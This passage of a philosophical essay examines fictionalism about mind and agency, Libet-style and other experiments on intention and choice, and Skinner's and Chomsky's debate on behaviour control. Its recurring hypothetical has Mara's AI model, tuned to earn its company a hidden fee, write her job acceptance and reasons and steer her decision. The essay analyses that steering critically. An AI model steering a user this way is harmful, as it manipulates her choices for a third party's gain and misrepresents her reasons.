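Toon's *Fictionalism and intentionality* takes Vaihinger's theory, which covered ideas of every sort, and applies it to thoughts. Toon adapts a myth by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars about a people whose language describes only outward behaviour, until a man called Jones starts to talk about thoughts, which are like speech but go on inside. Sellars has Jones propose a theory, whereas Toon has him offer metaphors. Toon's Jones suggests treating people as if they carried inner notebooks of things to remember and inner shopping lists of things they want, and he warns his neighbours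 that the notebooks and lists do not exist.

Toon takes his account of metaphor from Walton. When we say that George's money troubles are a heavy burden on him, we pretend that troubles are objects he has to carry. In doing so, we say something true about George, perhaps that his account is overdrawn and he lies awake worrying. If he had just won the lottery, the pretence would be out of place and our statement would be false. Similarly, when we say "Tom believes that the train leaves at 12.03", we pretend that Tom has an inner notebook. By doing so, we say that he will hurry when he sees that it is 12.02 and will answer "12.03" if asked.

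On this view, saying that Mara wanted harder work means that she behaved as if "harder work" were on an inner list. There is no list, but the pattern in her behaviour is real. Toon therefore calls it misleading to say simply that fictionalists deny the existence of mental states. He thinks a person has a belief or desire because of how she behaves, and would still have it if no one were there to describe her. Even a dog can know where it lives, though the notebook metaphor fits a dog less well because it cannot tell anyone its address.

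Wallace's *Mental Fictionalism* goes further, proposing that we treat folk psychology, the everyday theory that explains what people do by what they believe and want, as a story. The proposal is for people who are persuaded by the arguments against the existence of beliefs and desires but want to keep talking about them. On this view, "Joe believes there is beer in the fridge" is false if taken literally but true with "in the fiction" in front of it, just as it is true in the fiction that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. One difficulty is that folk psychology, unlike the Holmes stories, has no book in which to look up what is true in it. Wallace replies that its defenders and critics already agree that it is a unified theory, and that it is a short step from a theory to a story.

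Stories leave gaps, which Wallace counts as an advantage of fictionalism. Conan Doyle never tells us which soap Holmes uses, and there may be no answer. People also lack opinions and wishes about many things. If Chater is right that we improvise our motives, there may be no answer to whether Mara wanted challenging work a month before the offer came. A fictionalist can accept this more easily than someone who thinks her brain held a definite desire all along.

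Wallace has more difficulty with explanation. She wants to keep the claim that Joe ran to the fridge because he believed there was beer in it, and she suggests that things in a fiction can explain real events, as when Jason laughs because Superman gets his cape stuck in a phone booth. But Jason laughed because he was following the story, whereas Joe would have run to the fridge even if no one had ever thought up folk psychology. Whatever caused Joe to run was in him or around him, and Wallace still needs to show how a story about him explains why he ran. Toon can at least say that the belief is a pattern in Joe's behavior that includes his run to the fridge, although a pattern may also be unable to cause one of its own parts.

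Wallace and Toon are writing about thoughts, but their views extend to agency if acting for a reason means acting because of a belief and a desire. On Wallace's view, "Mara took the job because she wanted the work" is true only in the story. On Toon's view, it is a non-literal way of saying something true about Mara.

### The props

Walton's theory also explains why people cannot make up whatever they like about Mara. In a game of make-believe, a *prop* is a real object that helps to determine what is true in the game. Wallace describes one of Walton's examples, in which children pretend that the bikes in a garage are horses in a corral. If the garage holds five bikes, there are five horses in the game. A child who overlooks the bike behind the freezer is wrong about the number of horses, even though the horses are imaginary.

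The props in talk of agency are what people say, what they do and what they answer for. Mara told her friends that she was bored, read the contract and sent a message accepting the offer. If her brother asks why she is leaving, she gives him a reason, and if he reproaches her, she defends herself or apologises. By the rules of the game, a person who does all this counts as having decided for a reason. If she had sent the message in her sleep, the message would still be a prop, but the others would be missing, and she would later say that she had never meant to send it.

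These props are less reliable than bikes. Suppose that the assistant wrote both Mara's acceptance and the explanation to her brother, and that she sent them after a glance. Her words suggest that she weighed considerations she may not have noticed. Someone who wants to know whether she decided would have to question her further, or find out whether she would still have accepted if the work had been dull. The example shows that the rules of the game must cover more than what people say, though whether tampering with the props wrongs anyone is a separate question.

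A fictionalist can add such conditions to the rules, but each one makes the fiction harder to distinguish from the facts. If Mara counts as having decided only when her acceptance would have varied with what she wanted, then the rules set the same condition that List and Menzies set for a difference-making cause. A realist could fairly say that the facts used as props for the fiction of agency, when fully described, amount to agency itself.

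### Who does the pretending?

Fictionalists about the mind face an objection that fictionalists about numbers do not. Pretending seems to be a mental act. If beliefs, desires and imaginings are all fictions, it is hard to see how anyone could pretend that they exist. Toon calls this the worry about cognitive collapse.

People have long raised a similar objection against eliminative materialists, who say there are no beliefs. To assert something is to express a belief, so anyone who asserts this view seems to refute it. Paul Churchland answered that the objection assumes what he denies, because neuroscientists may one day explain assertion without mentioning belief. Wallace borrows this answer, saying that something goes on in people's heads when they pretend, even if our word "pretend" describes it badly.

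Toon thinks that fictionalists have more to do than eliminative materialists, who claim only that mental states do not exist. That claim does not itself assume that there are any. Fictionalists add that we should treat talk of mental states as a fiction, which seems to assume that people can imagine or make believe. If Toon replied that pretending, like believing, is a real pattern in behaviour, his account of talk about pretending would be circular, because he explains talk about such patterns as a kind of pretence.

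He solves this by treating pretence as public. An actor playing a police inspector may be thinking about the weekend, and may even believe some of his lines, but he is still pretending to be the inspector because of what he is doing on a stage in front of an audience. On this view, Jones's neighbours could tell stories and play games before they had any words for the mind, just as they could make assertions and ask questions.

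Public pretence needs public language, so Toon has to explain how words could mean anything without thoughts behind them. He adapts an answer from the philosopher John Haugeland, though he admits it is only a sketch. It starts with imaginary creatures who tend to copy one another, and who reward those who conform and punish those who do not. Customs arise among them, some involving tools. A screwdriver is *for* turning screws, so there is a right and a wrong way to use it. Sounds and marks can acquire uses in the same way, and their meaning is roughly their correct use.

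Toon returns to Vaihinger to explain why words on paper should have meaning if nothing in the head does. Our ordinary idea of a representation, he argues, comes from maps, diagrams and sentences, which represent things by social convention. Nothing inside a skull is subject to social conventions, so an inner representation, in the ordinary sense, is what Vaihinger calls a real fiction, like the atom without size. Toon allows that scientists may one day define a new sense in which brains contain representations. Since many scientists already use the word in a technical sense, his argument depends on how much the everyday idea matters.

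Toon's reply protects a fictionalist about thoughts better than it protects a fictionalist about agency. Pretending is something the actor does, whereas a man who mumbled the inspector's lines in a fever would not be pretending. The obvious difference is that the actor speaks his lines for a reason. Toon could describe this difference in terms of behaviour, since the actor would stop if the theatre caught fire and he takes notes from the director. But then people who show such patterns really do act for reasons in that sense, and only the picture of notebooks and lists inside them is a fiction. This kind of fictionalism leaves agency about as real as Dennett did. A bolder fictionalist who denies that people act for reasons even in this sense has to explain how there can be a game of make-believe, since playing one is itself something people do.

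### Would the practice survive the pretence?

Revolutionary fictionalists promise that life can go on much as before. In *The Second Revolution of Moral Fictionalism*, Gerritsen (2022) argues that they cannot keep this promise about morality. She criticizes Joyce, who thinks that no moral claims are true but recommends pretending that some are. When we think of an act as something that *must* be done, we are less likely to give in to weakness, which he thinks helps us cooperate and get what we want.

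Gerritsen asks which moral claims we should pretend are true. Joyce's only reason for keeping the pretence is that it helps each of us satisfy our preferences, so we should keep the claims that do this best and drop the rest, since he cannot choose them by whether they are true. Gerritsen compares the result with the philosopher David Gauthier's theory, which derives morality from agreements that benefit everyone who makes them. Gauthier admitted that such agreements do not cover people who have nothing to offer in return. A society of moral fictionalists would therefore have little reason to pretend that it has duties to distant strangers, animals, future generations or some severely disabled people.

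Gerritsen considers the reply that people care about others and would keep these duties out of sympathy. Psychologists have found that empathy favours people who are familiar or nearby, so it tends to be weakest for the strangers and future generations that the agreement leaves out. Habit might preserve the old duties for a while, but parents could raise their children without them. She concludes that the fiction would change morality far more than Joyce suggests, though not that he is wrong to recommend it.

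Her objection applies only partly to agency. When people talk about one another's reasons in order to predict what they will do, they gain nothing by changing the story to suit themselves. A friend who liked to think that Mara loved her home town would be surprised when she left. The props constrain this part of the fiction, because a story that ignores them stops being useful.

People also use talk of agency to decide whom to blame and whom to consult, so a false story about someone's agency can benefit whoever tells it. When Mara complains, the company behind her assistant would gain from saying that she made up her own mind. When it tunes the assistant's answers, it would gain from treating her as a mechanism. Someone who keeps the fiction only because it is useful to them has no reason to apply it consistently. The people most at risk are those who give others little to base the fiction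 on, such as infants and adults with advanced dementia, who may want things and try to get them but cannot explain or defend what they do.

A fictionalist can limit the damage in two ways. She can be a hermeneutic fictionalist and hold that people were never speaking literally, so nothing has to change. Or she can choose a fiction because it is good for everyone it affects, rather than because it suits each speaker. Joyce cannot take the second option because he denies that there are moral reasons to consider other people's good. A fictionalist about agency can accept such reasons, but she must then explain how they can exist if nobody really acts for reasons.

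### Does believing in free will improve behaviour?

Defenders of the fiction and of the illusion both say it does some good, and psychologists have tried to measure this. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published two experiments on cheating. In the first, some participants read a passage claiming that science has shown free will to be an illusion, and others read one on a different subject. All then did mental arithmetic on a computer that displayed each answer unless they pressed a key. Those who had read that free will is an illusion pressed the key less often. In the second experiment, participants marked their own tests and paid themselves for each correct answer, and those who had read statements against free will took more money.

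These results seemed to support Smilansky's fears, but other researchers who repeated the experiments, often with many more participants, did not find the increase in cheating. Oliver Genschow and colleagues later combined many published and unpublished experiments in a meta-analysis. They found that texts against free will only slightly weakened people's belief in it. After correcting for small samples and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, they found little evidence that the weakened belief changed people's behavior.

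Smilansky could still be right, since a slight, brief change of opinion in a laboratory may be a poor guide to a society that has given up the belief altogether. But the experiments on cheating are no longer good evidence for his view.

The experiments are even weaker evidence about fictionalism. Researchers gave participants arguments against free will, but did not ask them to doubt that people act for reasons, or to carry on with a belief as a fiction, as revolutionary fictionalists recommend. To test that recommendation, researchers would have to compare people who give up talk of choice and reasons with people who keep the talk but stop believing it. The first group would be hard to recruit, because someone who never asked why other people did things, and never gave reasons of her own, could hardly keep a job or a friend. This is good evidence that the talk is useful, but realists also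 expect it to be useful, because they think it is true.

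## Whether intentions cause actions: the experimental evidence

If talk of people's reasons is useful because it is true, their intentions should affect what they do. The reply to Kim left open whether they do, because an unconscious process might produce both an act and the thought that comes before it. Researchers have looked for signs of this by comparing the timing of people's intentions and brain activity, and by misleading people about what they have done. They have also run a more direct test by changing people's intentions and observing the effect on their behavior.

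### Does the brain decide before the person does?

In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that a slow negative drift in the voltage on a person's scalp begins a second or more before she moves at a time she chooses. They called this drift the readiness potential. Benjamin Libet and his colleagues wanted to know when during this drift the conscious intention to move appears. In their 1983 experiment, participants watched a spot travel round a clock face and flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it, without planning ahead. Then they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move.

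*A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) reports that Libet's analysis included only five people. On average, the readiness potential began about 335 milliseconds before the reported intention, which came about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2016) instead puts the start of Libet's readiness potential about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and *Volition and the Brain* gives an average of 635 milliseconds, with a range from 1,200 down to 225. On any of these figures, the brain activity began before the reported intention. Libet concluded that the brain begins voluntary acts unconsciously, though he thought people might still have time to veto them.

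His conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- People can report accurately when an intention began.
- The start of the readiness potential marks a decision to move.
- Decisions that people care about work in the same way as flexing a wrist on a whim.

Reports of when an intention began are hard to check. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* concludes that reports made with Libet's clock are imprecise at best, and that at worst people have no access to their intentions and make up a time afterwards from what they saw and felt as they moved. The order of the questions also seems to matter. In experiments that Braun and colleagues describe, some participants reported when they became aware of moving in one series of trials, then when they had intended to move in a second series. Like Libet's participants, they put the intention earlier than the awareness. Others did the two series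 in the opposite order and put both at about the same time relative to the movement.

Braun and colleagues pooled published and unpublished studies and found a sequence of events broadly like Libet's. But only six studies had measured the interval that matters most for free will, between the brain activity and the reported intention, and the pooled estimate of it was very uncertain.

In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues reported a longer gap, of several seconds, which would make errors in reading a clock matter less. Their participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed a left or right button whenever they liked, while a stream of letters on a screen served as the clock. A computer program could use patterns of activity in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex to predict which button a person would press, seconds before she reported having decided.

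However, the program's predictions were only modestly better than guessing. If the brain had already made the decision, a good measurement of the right area should reveal it almost every time. Predictions would also be weak if the scanner had picked up a slight leaning towards one button that the person could still overcome. For example, people who try to press at random tend to avoid repeating themselves, so traces of the last press might help to predict the next. Brain scans are crude, so the low accuracy does not rule out an early decision, but the experiment gives little reason to believe in one.

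### What the readiness potential measures

A 2002 study by Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller provided some evidence against Libet's second assumption. They found that the part of the readiness potential specific to the hand about to move began *after* the reported intention, but the earlier part still needed explaining.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that it comes mostly from random fluctuations. Psychologists often model a decision as a running total of evidence that triggers a response when it reaches a threshold. Participants in Libet's task have no evidence about when to move, so Schurger and colleagues supposed that the total consists of a steady push and random noise. In a standard form of the model, the total *x* changes over each short step of time Δt like this:

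x(t + Δt) = x(t) + (I − k·x(t))·Δt + c·ξ·√Δt

Here *I* is the push that comes from knowing that one should move fairly soon, and *k* is the rate at which the total leaks away. The last term is the noise, where *ξ* is a new random number at each step and *c* sets the size of the noise. Without noise, the total would rise until the push and the leak balanced, at *I/k*. If *I* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, it would level off at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the person would never move unless the noise raised the total to the threshold.

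Each total starts from the one before, so it usually climbs to the threshold over many steps. Researchers unintentionally select these climbs because they average only the stretches of recording that end in a movement. Suppose someone took the price charts of a hundred shares, lined them up at the moment each first reached $100, and averaged them. The average would rise smoothly towards $100 even if every price had moved at random, so the start of the rise would not be evidence that something had happened then to send the prices to $100.

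Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's experiment and fitted their model to how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the early part of the average readiness potential of 14 participants. This was a real test of the model because they had not adjusted it to fit the brain recordings.

They also tested a new prediction with a second task, in which a click sometimes interrupted participants as they waited, and they had to press the button as fast as they could. If the total is always drifting up and down, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. As predicted, the fastest third of responses followed a slow negative drift in the recordings that had begun well before the click, while the slowest third did not. Participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they had no way to predict it. The researchers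 also excluded the few trials on which people said that the click had come just as they were about to move.

On this account, the brain commits to moving only when the total crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Participants in the study reported feeling the urge to move an average of 152 milliseconds before the press. The apparent gap between the brain's decision and the person's would then come from mistaking the start of the drift for the decision. Schurger and colleagues say they have shown only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, not that it does.

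Other studies suggest that more than noise is involved. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people who chose when to skip a long wait with people who skipped it when told to. Brain activity became more uniform from trial to trial before the chosen skips, as though a consistent process were preparing them. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports that researchers could predict three to five seconds ahead when mice would pull a lever, and that the neural activity had structure that randomness would not explain.

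*Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) tested whether the early readiness potential goes with an awareness of getting ready to move. Participants waited about three seconds and then pressed the space bar whenever they wanted. On roughly half the trials a tone sounded at an unpredictable moment, and they had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to press. The researchers recruited 24 people and analysed the brain recordings of 20. The voltage before the tone was much the same whether people said yes or no.

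Some earlier studies had found a link between the readiness potential and such reports. Gavenas and colleagues could reproduce it by counting trials as "yes" answers when people pressed within 200 milliseconds of the tone, too late to stop themselves. The earlier results may therefore have come from people who had already begun to move. People's reports were, however, associated with a change in the rhythm of activity over the motor cortex shortly before the tone. Because the method involves stopping a movement, it can't show when that movement would have happened.

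Gavenas and colleagues acknowledge that much of the same data also fits a rival model, in which the total rises steadily at a speed that varies from trial to trial. Researchers still disagree about how much of the build-up is noise. But Libet's argument is much weaker under either model, because neither treats the start of the build-up as a special event, let alone a decision.

### Choices that matter

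Libet's participants had a reason to flex their wrists, since they had agreed to take part, but no reason to do it at one moment rather than another. Even if an unconscious process determined when they flexed, they could still have flexed for a reason. Similarly, someone who wants a tin of soup has a reason to take one from a shelf of identical tins, but no reason to take a particular one. Mara's decision was different because she had reasons both to accept and to decline.

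Uri Maoz and colleagues compared the two kinds of choice in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019). They had 18 people rate all the charities in the study, then showed them the names of two at a time and asked them to press a left or right key. In some blocks of trials, the key they pressed determined which charity would receive $1,000. In others, each charity received $500 whichever key they pressed. Participants saw the same kinds of screen and made the same movements in both kinds of block.

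A clear readiness potential preceded choices that made no difference, but the researchers found none before choices that mattered. In the last second before the button press, the voltage fell by a statistically reliable amount in 14 of the 18 people for the choices that did not matter, and in only five for those that did. People took longer over the choices that mattered, about 2.3 seconds compared with one second, but the difference in readiness potential remained when the researchers compared the faster deciders on choices that mattered with the slower deciders on choices that did not.

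Showing that a signal is absent is harder than showing that it is present. The researchers' original analysis was inconclusive about whether the readiness potential was absent before the important choices, and the evidence for its absence became moderate only when they measured the voltage against a later baseline. They say the signal may be much weaker rather than absent. But if the readiness potential were the brain's way of deciding, it should have appeared whenever people decided.

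The study does not show that *conscious* thought produced the important choices. Maoz and colleagues suggest that a different part of the brain compares the value of the options, and people might not be fully aware of this process. But they expect it to follow what people value, and someone whose choices depend on what she values is acting for reasons, whether or not she is aware of the process.

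### Do people know what they caused?

In a 1999 experiment called "I Spy", Wegner and Wheatley tried to make people feel responsible for an effect they had not produced. A participant and a partner who was secretly working with the researchers rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor round a picture of many small objects, stopping every so often. The participant heard words through headphones, some of which named objects in the picture.

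On some trials, the partner was told to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan. The participant heard the word "swan" at different times before or after the stop, then rated how much she had intended the stop. Participants gave higher ratings when the word came shortly before the stop than when it came long before or just afterwards. Wegner's principle of priority predicts this, because a thought that comes shortly before an action seems to cause it.

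But the researchers had made it hard to tell who was in control. Two people moved one cursor, and one of them was deceiving the other about who controlled it. A ventriloquist can make an audience hear a dummy speak, but the same people are usually right about who is talking in ordinary conversation. The "I Spy" study is good evidence that we partly infer whether we caused an action, and that this inference can be wrong. It does not test whether an intention moves the hand, because the participant's hand did not stop the cursor on the trials that matter.

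Brain damage can separate control from the feeling of control in both directions. *The Phenomenology of Agency* (Bayne, 2008) describes patients with an anarchic hand, which may take food from a neighbour's plate while they insist that the hand has a will of its own. Patients with utilisation behaviour respond to whatever is in front of them, for example by putting on sunglasses when they are already wearing a pair, but they do not disown what they do. One patient had an anarchic left hand and showed utilisation behaviour with his right, but only the left hand troubled him. Going by his feelings, he would conclude that he controlled only his right hand, though neither hand was doing much to serve his goals.

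### Do people know why they chose?

In a study published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice. On some trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the *other* photograph. Most of the time, people did not notice. They explained why they preferred a face they had turned down a few seconds earlier, and some mentioned features that only this face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

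A person who says she chose a face for its earrings, when the face she chose had none, cannot be reporting what led her to choose it. Yet she gives this explanation as readily as a true one, and the researchers found few differences between what people said about switched and unswitched photographs. Explanations of unswitched choices may therefore also be partly invented, even when they fit the chosen face.

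However, the switch came after people had chosen, so it leaves open whether they had reasons when they pointed to the first face. They may have liked its smile and then forgotten, or liked the face for reasons they could never have put into words. The choice also mattered little to them, whereas Mara would notice if the firm responded as if she had declined.

The result is still a problem for anyone who treats Mara's explanation as proof of her reasons. If the assistant sent her a slightly wrong summary of why she had accepted, she might well adopt it. Her friends would learn more about her reasons by looking at what she did when her circumstances changed.

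### Measuring the feeling of control

Asking people whether they did something is a clumsy way to study their sense of agency, because in ordinary life the answer is usually obvious. Psychologists have therefore looked for signs that people do not report directly. *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) explains the best-known sign, intentional binding. A participant watches a rotating clock hand and presses a key, and a tone follows 250 milliseconds later. She then judges when she pressed the key or when she heard the tone. People judge the press to be slightly later, and the tone slightly earlier, than when either occurs alone, so the interval seems shorter than it was. This shift did not happen when something else moved the participant's finger, so researchers took it as a sign of agency.

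Haggard also cites experiments in which people showed less binding when they acted under orders, as one would expect if binding reflected how far they felt the choice was theirs. Other experiments varied how often the tone followed the press. When it usually did, people judged the press to be later even on trials without a tone, so they must have been predicting the tone. When the tone was less likely, the shift appeared only if the tone sounded. Since the tone came after the press, people must have revised their sense of when they had acted.

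Critics doubt that binding measures agency. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, cites studies suggesting that binding can come from believing that one event causes another, from being able to predict the second event, or from where people direct their attention. If people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, binding measures a belief about causes, whether or not anyone acted. Haggard himself reports a meta-analysis that found binding, though weaker, when people only watched someone else act. Several studies have also found that binding does not correlate with how much control people say they have, so either one of the measures is wrong or they measure different things.

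Intentional binding may respond to whether an action is voluntary, but also to other factors, much as the pulse rises with both fear and exercise. Researchers can still learn something from it when they vary only whether an action is voluntary. But weaker binding in people using a new device is not enough to conclude that they feel less in control.

Kong's larger complaint is that researchers have mostly measured the wrong part of an action. She distinguishes the feelings of causing an effect (such as a tone), controlling one's movements, and having made a decision. She says the first dominates the research and the last is almost absent from it. Haggard agrees that most experiments have told participants more or less what to do and then asked about the outcome. He gives the example of someone clicking a button on a website to arrange a trip overseas, where psychologists know a good deal about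 how it feels to click but very little about how it feels to decide to go.

Kong describes a 2021 experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues in which participants believed that either a movement or a particular thought set off a sound. They reported about as much control over the sound in both cases, which suggests that researchers could study the sense of having decided without requiring people to move. But the participants' belief about the cause was enough to produce the feeling of control, so a better measure of how it feels to decide would still not show whether Mara's reasons caused her decision.

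### Does changing an intention change what people do?

Timing is a poor guide to causes. Even if Libet had been right that unconscious brain activity always comes before an intention, that activity could cause the intention, which could then cause the action. Similarly, a fire alarm rings only after a fire has started, but people may leave the building because of the alarm. One could test this by switching off the alarm during randomly chosen fire drills and comparing how many people leave with and without it.

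Psychologists have done something similar with intentions. In the 1990s, Peter Gollwitzer began to study *implementation intentions*, plans of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". Someone who intends to exercise more might add "if it is Monday and I have finished work, I will go straight to the pool". In a typical experiment, all the participants have the same goal, and the researchers randomly assign some of them to make an if-then plan. In one early study, Sheina Orbell and colleagues recruited women who meant to check their breasts for lumps and asked some of them to write down when and where they would do it. Those women were much more likely to do the check than the women who had not made a plan.

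Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled the experiments available in 2006 and found that if-then plans had a medium to large effect, by psychologists' standards, on whether people reached their goals. In a much larger meta-analysis in 2024, Sheeran, Gollwitzer and a colleague found small to fairly large benefits, depending on the outcome. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people were strongly motivated, and when people rehearsed them.

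Random assignment guards against a hidden common cause. If an unconscious process produced both the plan and the behaviour, people who planned would act more often even if the plan did nothing. Because chance decides here who makes a plan, no process already at work in the participants can explain the difference between the groups. The comparison is also close to the test List and Menzies propose, because it shows what people do with the intention and what similar people do without it.

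A sceptic can object that the instructions change more than people's intentions. Being asked to write a plan may remind people of the goal or make them feel watched by the researchers, and some may claim to have carried out a plan when they did not. These are good reasons to compare planners with people who spend as long thinking about the same goal, and to measure behaviour without relying on participants' own reports. But the effect depends on the form of the plan, which counts against the objection, because a mere reminder should work as well without an "if" and a "then".

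The plans are thought to work by making the situation easier to notice and the response more automatic. When Monday comes, the swimmer may set off for the pool without thinking. Wegner could accept this, since he denied that the conscious thought just before an act causes it. But the plan was itself a conscious thought, and it affected what she did days later. This is hard to explain if conscious thoughts *never* affect behaviour.

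If-then plans suggest another way to understand Libet's experiment. *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* (2019) argues that participants form conditional intentions at the beginning, which set up the process that later produces each movement. *The performance of mind* points out that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move their fingers before any readiness potential began. They were late only in noticing the exact moment. If Libet had asked them to sit still, they would have formed a different intention and would not have flexed their wrists.

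The charity experiment by Maoz and colleagues provides a further test, although they designed it for another purpose. When the key decided which charity received the money, people chose the one they had rated higher 91% of the time, and 99% of the time when they had a clear preference. When both charities received the same amount, people chose the higher-rated one 52% of the time, which is about chance. Their preferences were the same throughout, but their beliefs about what the key would do differed. Changing the belief, one part of their reasons, changed what they did in the direction we would expect from their desires.

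In 2006, Thomas Webb and Sheeran pooled experiments that had changed people's intentions, and found that behaviour changed less than the intentions had. People forget, lose heart, or go back to old habits. The experiments compare groups, so an average benefit might come from a plan that was decisive for some people and had no effect on others. They cannot show whether Mara's intention made the difference on the evening she accepted.

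### Which views the results could overturn

These experiments favour the view that intentions can be causes, against Wegner's claim that conscious thoughts do not cause the acts we attribute to them. Wegner would have had good evidence that people's reasons make no difference if Maoz and colleagues had found that brain activity settled each donation before people read the names of the charities, or if making if-then plans had turned out to have no effect. His account of how people come to *feel* that they willed an act remains plausible.

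Chater's view fits these results better. He thinks people improvise their motives, so he would expect choice blindness. He has more trouble explaining why people's donations agreed so closely with their earlier ratings, but he can say that they were following the precedent of their own recent ratings.

Choice blindness poses little problem for realists who hold only that reasons help cause actions. It is a problem for anyone who thinks that an agent must also know her reasons, because people would then often fail to act for reasons when they were sure that they had.

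None of this evidence supports the realists who think that agency requires indeterminism. The noise in Schurger's model stands for whatever the model leaves out, and deterministic processes in the brain could produce it. The model gives List's view some support, because the same intention to move soon is compatible with moving now or half a second later. But it shows these alternatives only for a choice that nobody has any reason to make one way rather than the other.

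Dennett's view would be undermined only if people's behavior could no longer be predicted from their beliefs and desires. All these experiments relied on participants understanding what the researchers wanted and mostly doing it. Fictionalists can accept all the results too, because they agree with realists about how people behave.

The research on if-then plans fits the views of Pereboom and Sapolsky. A participant who went swimming because of her plan had the plan because she was randomly assigned to the group that made one. She didn't control the assignment or the character that made her cooperate.

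No experimental result could refute Kim's exclusion argument. Researchers cannot give someone a new intention without also changing her brain, so a defender of the argument can always say that the change in her brain, not the intention, caused her action.

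## Whether protecting agency depends on its being real

Since no experiment could refute every argument against agency, the case for protecting people would be more secure if it held whether or not agency is real. Someone who thinks it would collapse can offer the following *dependence argument* about Mara and the company that earned a hidden fee when she moved abroad:

1. Steering a person wrongs her only if it bypasses her agency.
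2. If agency is a fiction, there is no agency to bypass.
3. Agency is a fiction.
4. Therefore, the company did not wrong Mara by steering her.

In this argument, steering someone means choosing what she sees or hears so that she will do a particular thing. Steering bypasses her agency if it gets her to do that thing without weighing the reasons for and against it. The conclusion follows from the premises. Realists can deny that agency is a fiction, but a fictionalist who thinks the company wronged Mara has to reject one of the first two premises.

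### Skinner's technology of behaviour

The psychologist B. F. Skinner drew much the same conclusion as the dependence argument and welcomed it. He spent his career studying how consequences shape what animals do. If food arrives whenever a hungry pigeon pecks a disc, the pigeon pecks more often, and Skinner called the food a *reinforcer*. *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (Skinner, 1971) applied this idea to humans.

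Skinner rejected the idea of "autonomous man", the person inside us whom we credit with starting our actions. Time's *Skinner's Utopia* reported that he regarded belief in this inner man as a superstition. Skinner thought we invoke him only to explain behaviour whose causes we have not yet found. "His existence depends upon our ignorance", he wrote in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 1* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2021).

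Skinner thought the superstition did damage. He wanted to deal with overpopulation, pollution and the threat of nuclear war by changing the conditions under which people act, and he complained that the defenders of freedom would accept only methods too weak to work. One such method was Socrates's way of teaching. Socrates led an uneducated slave boy through a geometrical proof by asking him questions, and claimed that the boy had known it all along. Skinner replied that the boy had learnt nothing, since there was no sign that he could repeat the proof by himself. Skinner thought the method was popular because the pupil gets the credit if it succeeds and the teacher escapes the blame if it fails.

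Skinner gave a similar account of persuasion. Suppose a child is using a knife dangerously. We can take the knife away, punish him, or explain what happens to people who cut towards themselves. Skinner held that the explanation works only because earlier training has taught the child to respond to instructions, even though it looks like an appeal to his reason. In Skinner's view, people approve of changing minds because it is an ineffective way to change behaviour, so the persuader can deny that he is controlling anyone. Once a method of changing minds clearly works, they call it propaganda or brainwashing.

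On this view, a friend who gives Mara frank advice and an assistant tuned to earn a fee both change the probability that she will accept. We can ask how well each method works and what its consequences are, but not which one respects her freedom. Skinner did care about the consequences. He opposed punishment and threats, and the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (2021) quotes him as hoping that his proposals would make people "feel freer than ever before".

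He was right that nobody decides free of influence. An assistant that lists considerations has to put one first, and a friend who keeps quiet leaves Mara to be influenced by whoever speaks up. But that does not mean all influences are alike.

### Chomsky's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the book within months. Skinner had argued that physics advanced when physicists stopped attributing purposes to falling bodies, and that psychologists should likewise stop attributing purposes to people. In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, Chomsky (1971) answered that physicists were right about rocks because rocks have no purposes, and that Skinner still had to show the same was true of people.

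Chomsky also denied that persuasion is control in Skinner's sense. A reinforcer makes behaviour more likely by following it, as food follows a pigeon's peck. Skinner hoped his book would persuade readers to give behavioural scientists more power, but the book would come before that behaviour, not after it. Skinner could call the book a reinforcer only by using the word loosely, to mean little more than "something that influences people". Chomsky concluded that Skinner's thesis is false if we take his terms strictly and empty if we do not.

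His best argument is that a proof loses its force when its steps are shuffled, at least for a rational person, because the conclusion no longer follows. If persuasion worked merely by mentioning pleasant consequences, the order of the steps would not matter. Persuasion can also be strong. A doctor who gives a smoker good reasons to expect lung cancer may change the smoker's behaviour more than any system of rewards.

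This argument requires only that people sometimes respond to whether one thing supports another, which could be true in a deterministic world and without an uncaused inner self. The argument also suggests a test for Mara's assistant. The considerations it listed were separate points, not steps in a proof, so their order should not have affected how well they supported taking the job. If reordering them would have changed Mara's mind, something other than their support for the conclusion was influencing her.

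Chomsky's political objections to Skinner vary more in strength. He argued that nothing in Skinner's approach rules out a police state, and imagined a well-run concentration camp in which the inmates behave so well, for fear of the ovens, that nobody has to punish them. But the ovens are a threat, and Skinner wanted to remove threats too. Another of Chomsky's examples is harder to answer. If a government reserved good jobs for people who say what it approves of, it would be controlling speech through rewards alone, and Skinner's dislike of punishment would give him no grounds to object.

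Chomsky thought that Skinner's science was as compatible with libertarianism as with fascism, because it implied nothing about how to organise society. That is also a reason to doubt that protecting agency depends on its being real. Even if autonomous man does not exist, that alone does not settle how we may treat people.

### Wrongs that do not depend on agency

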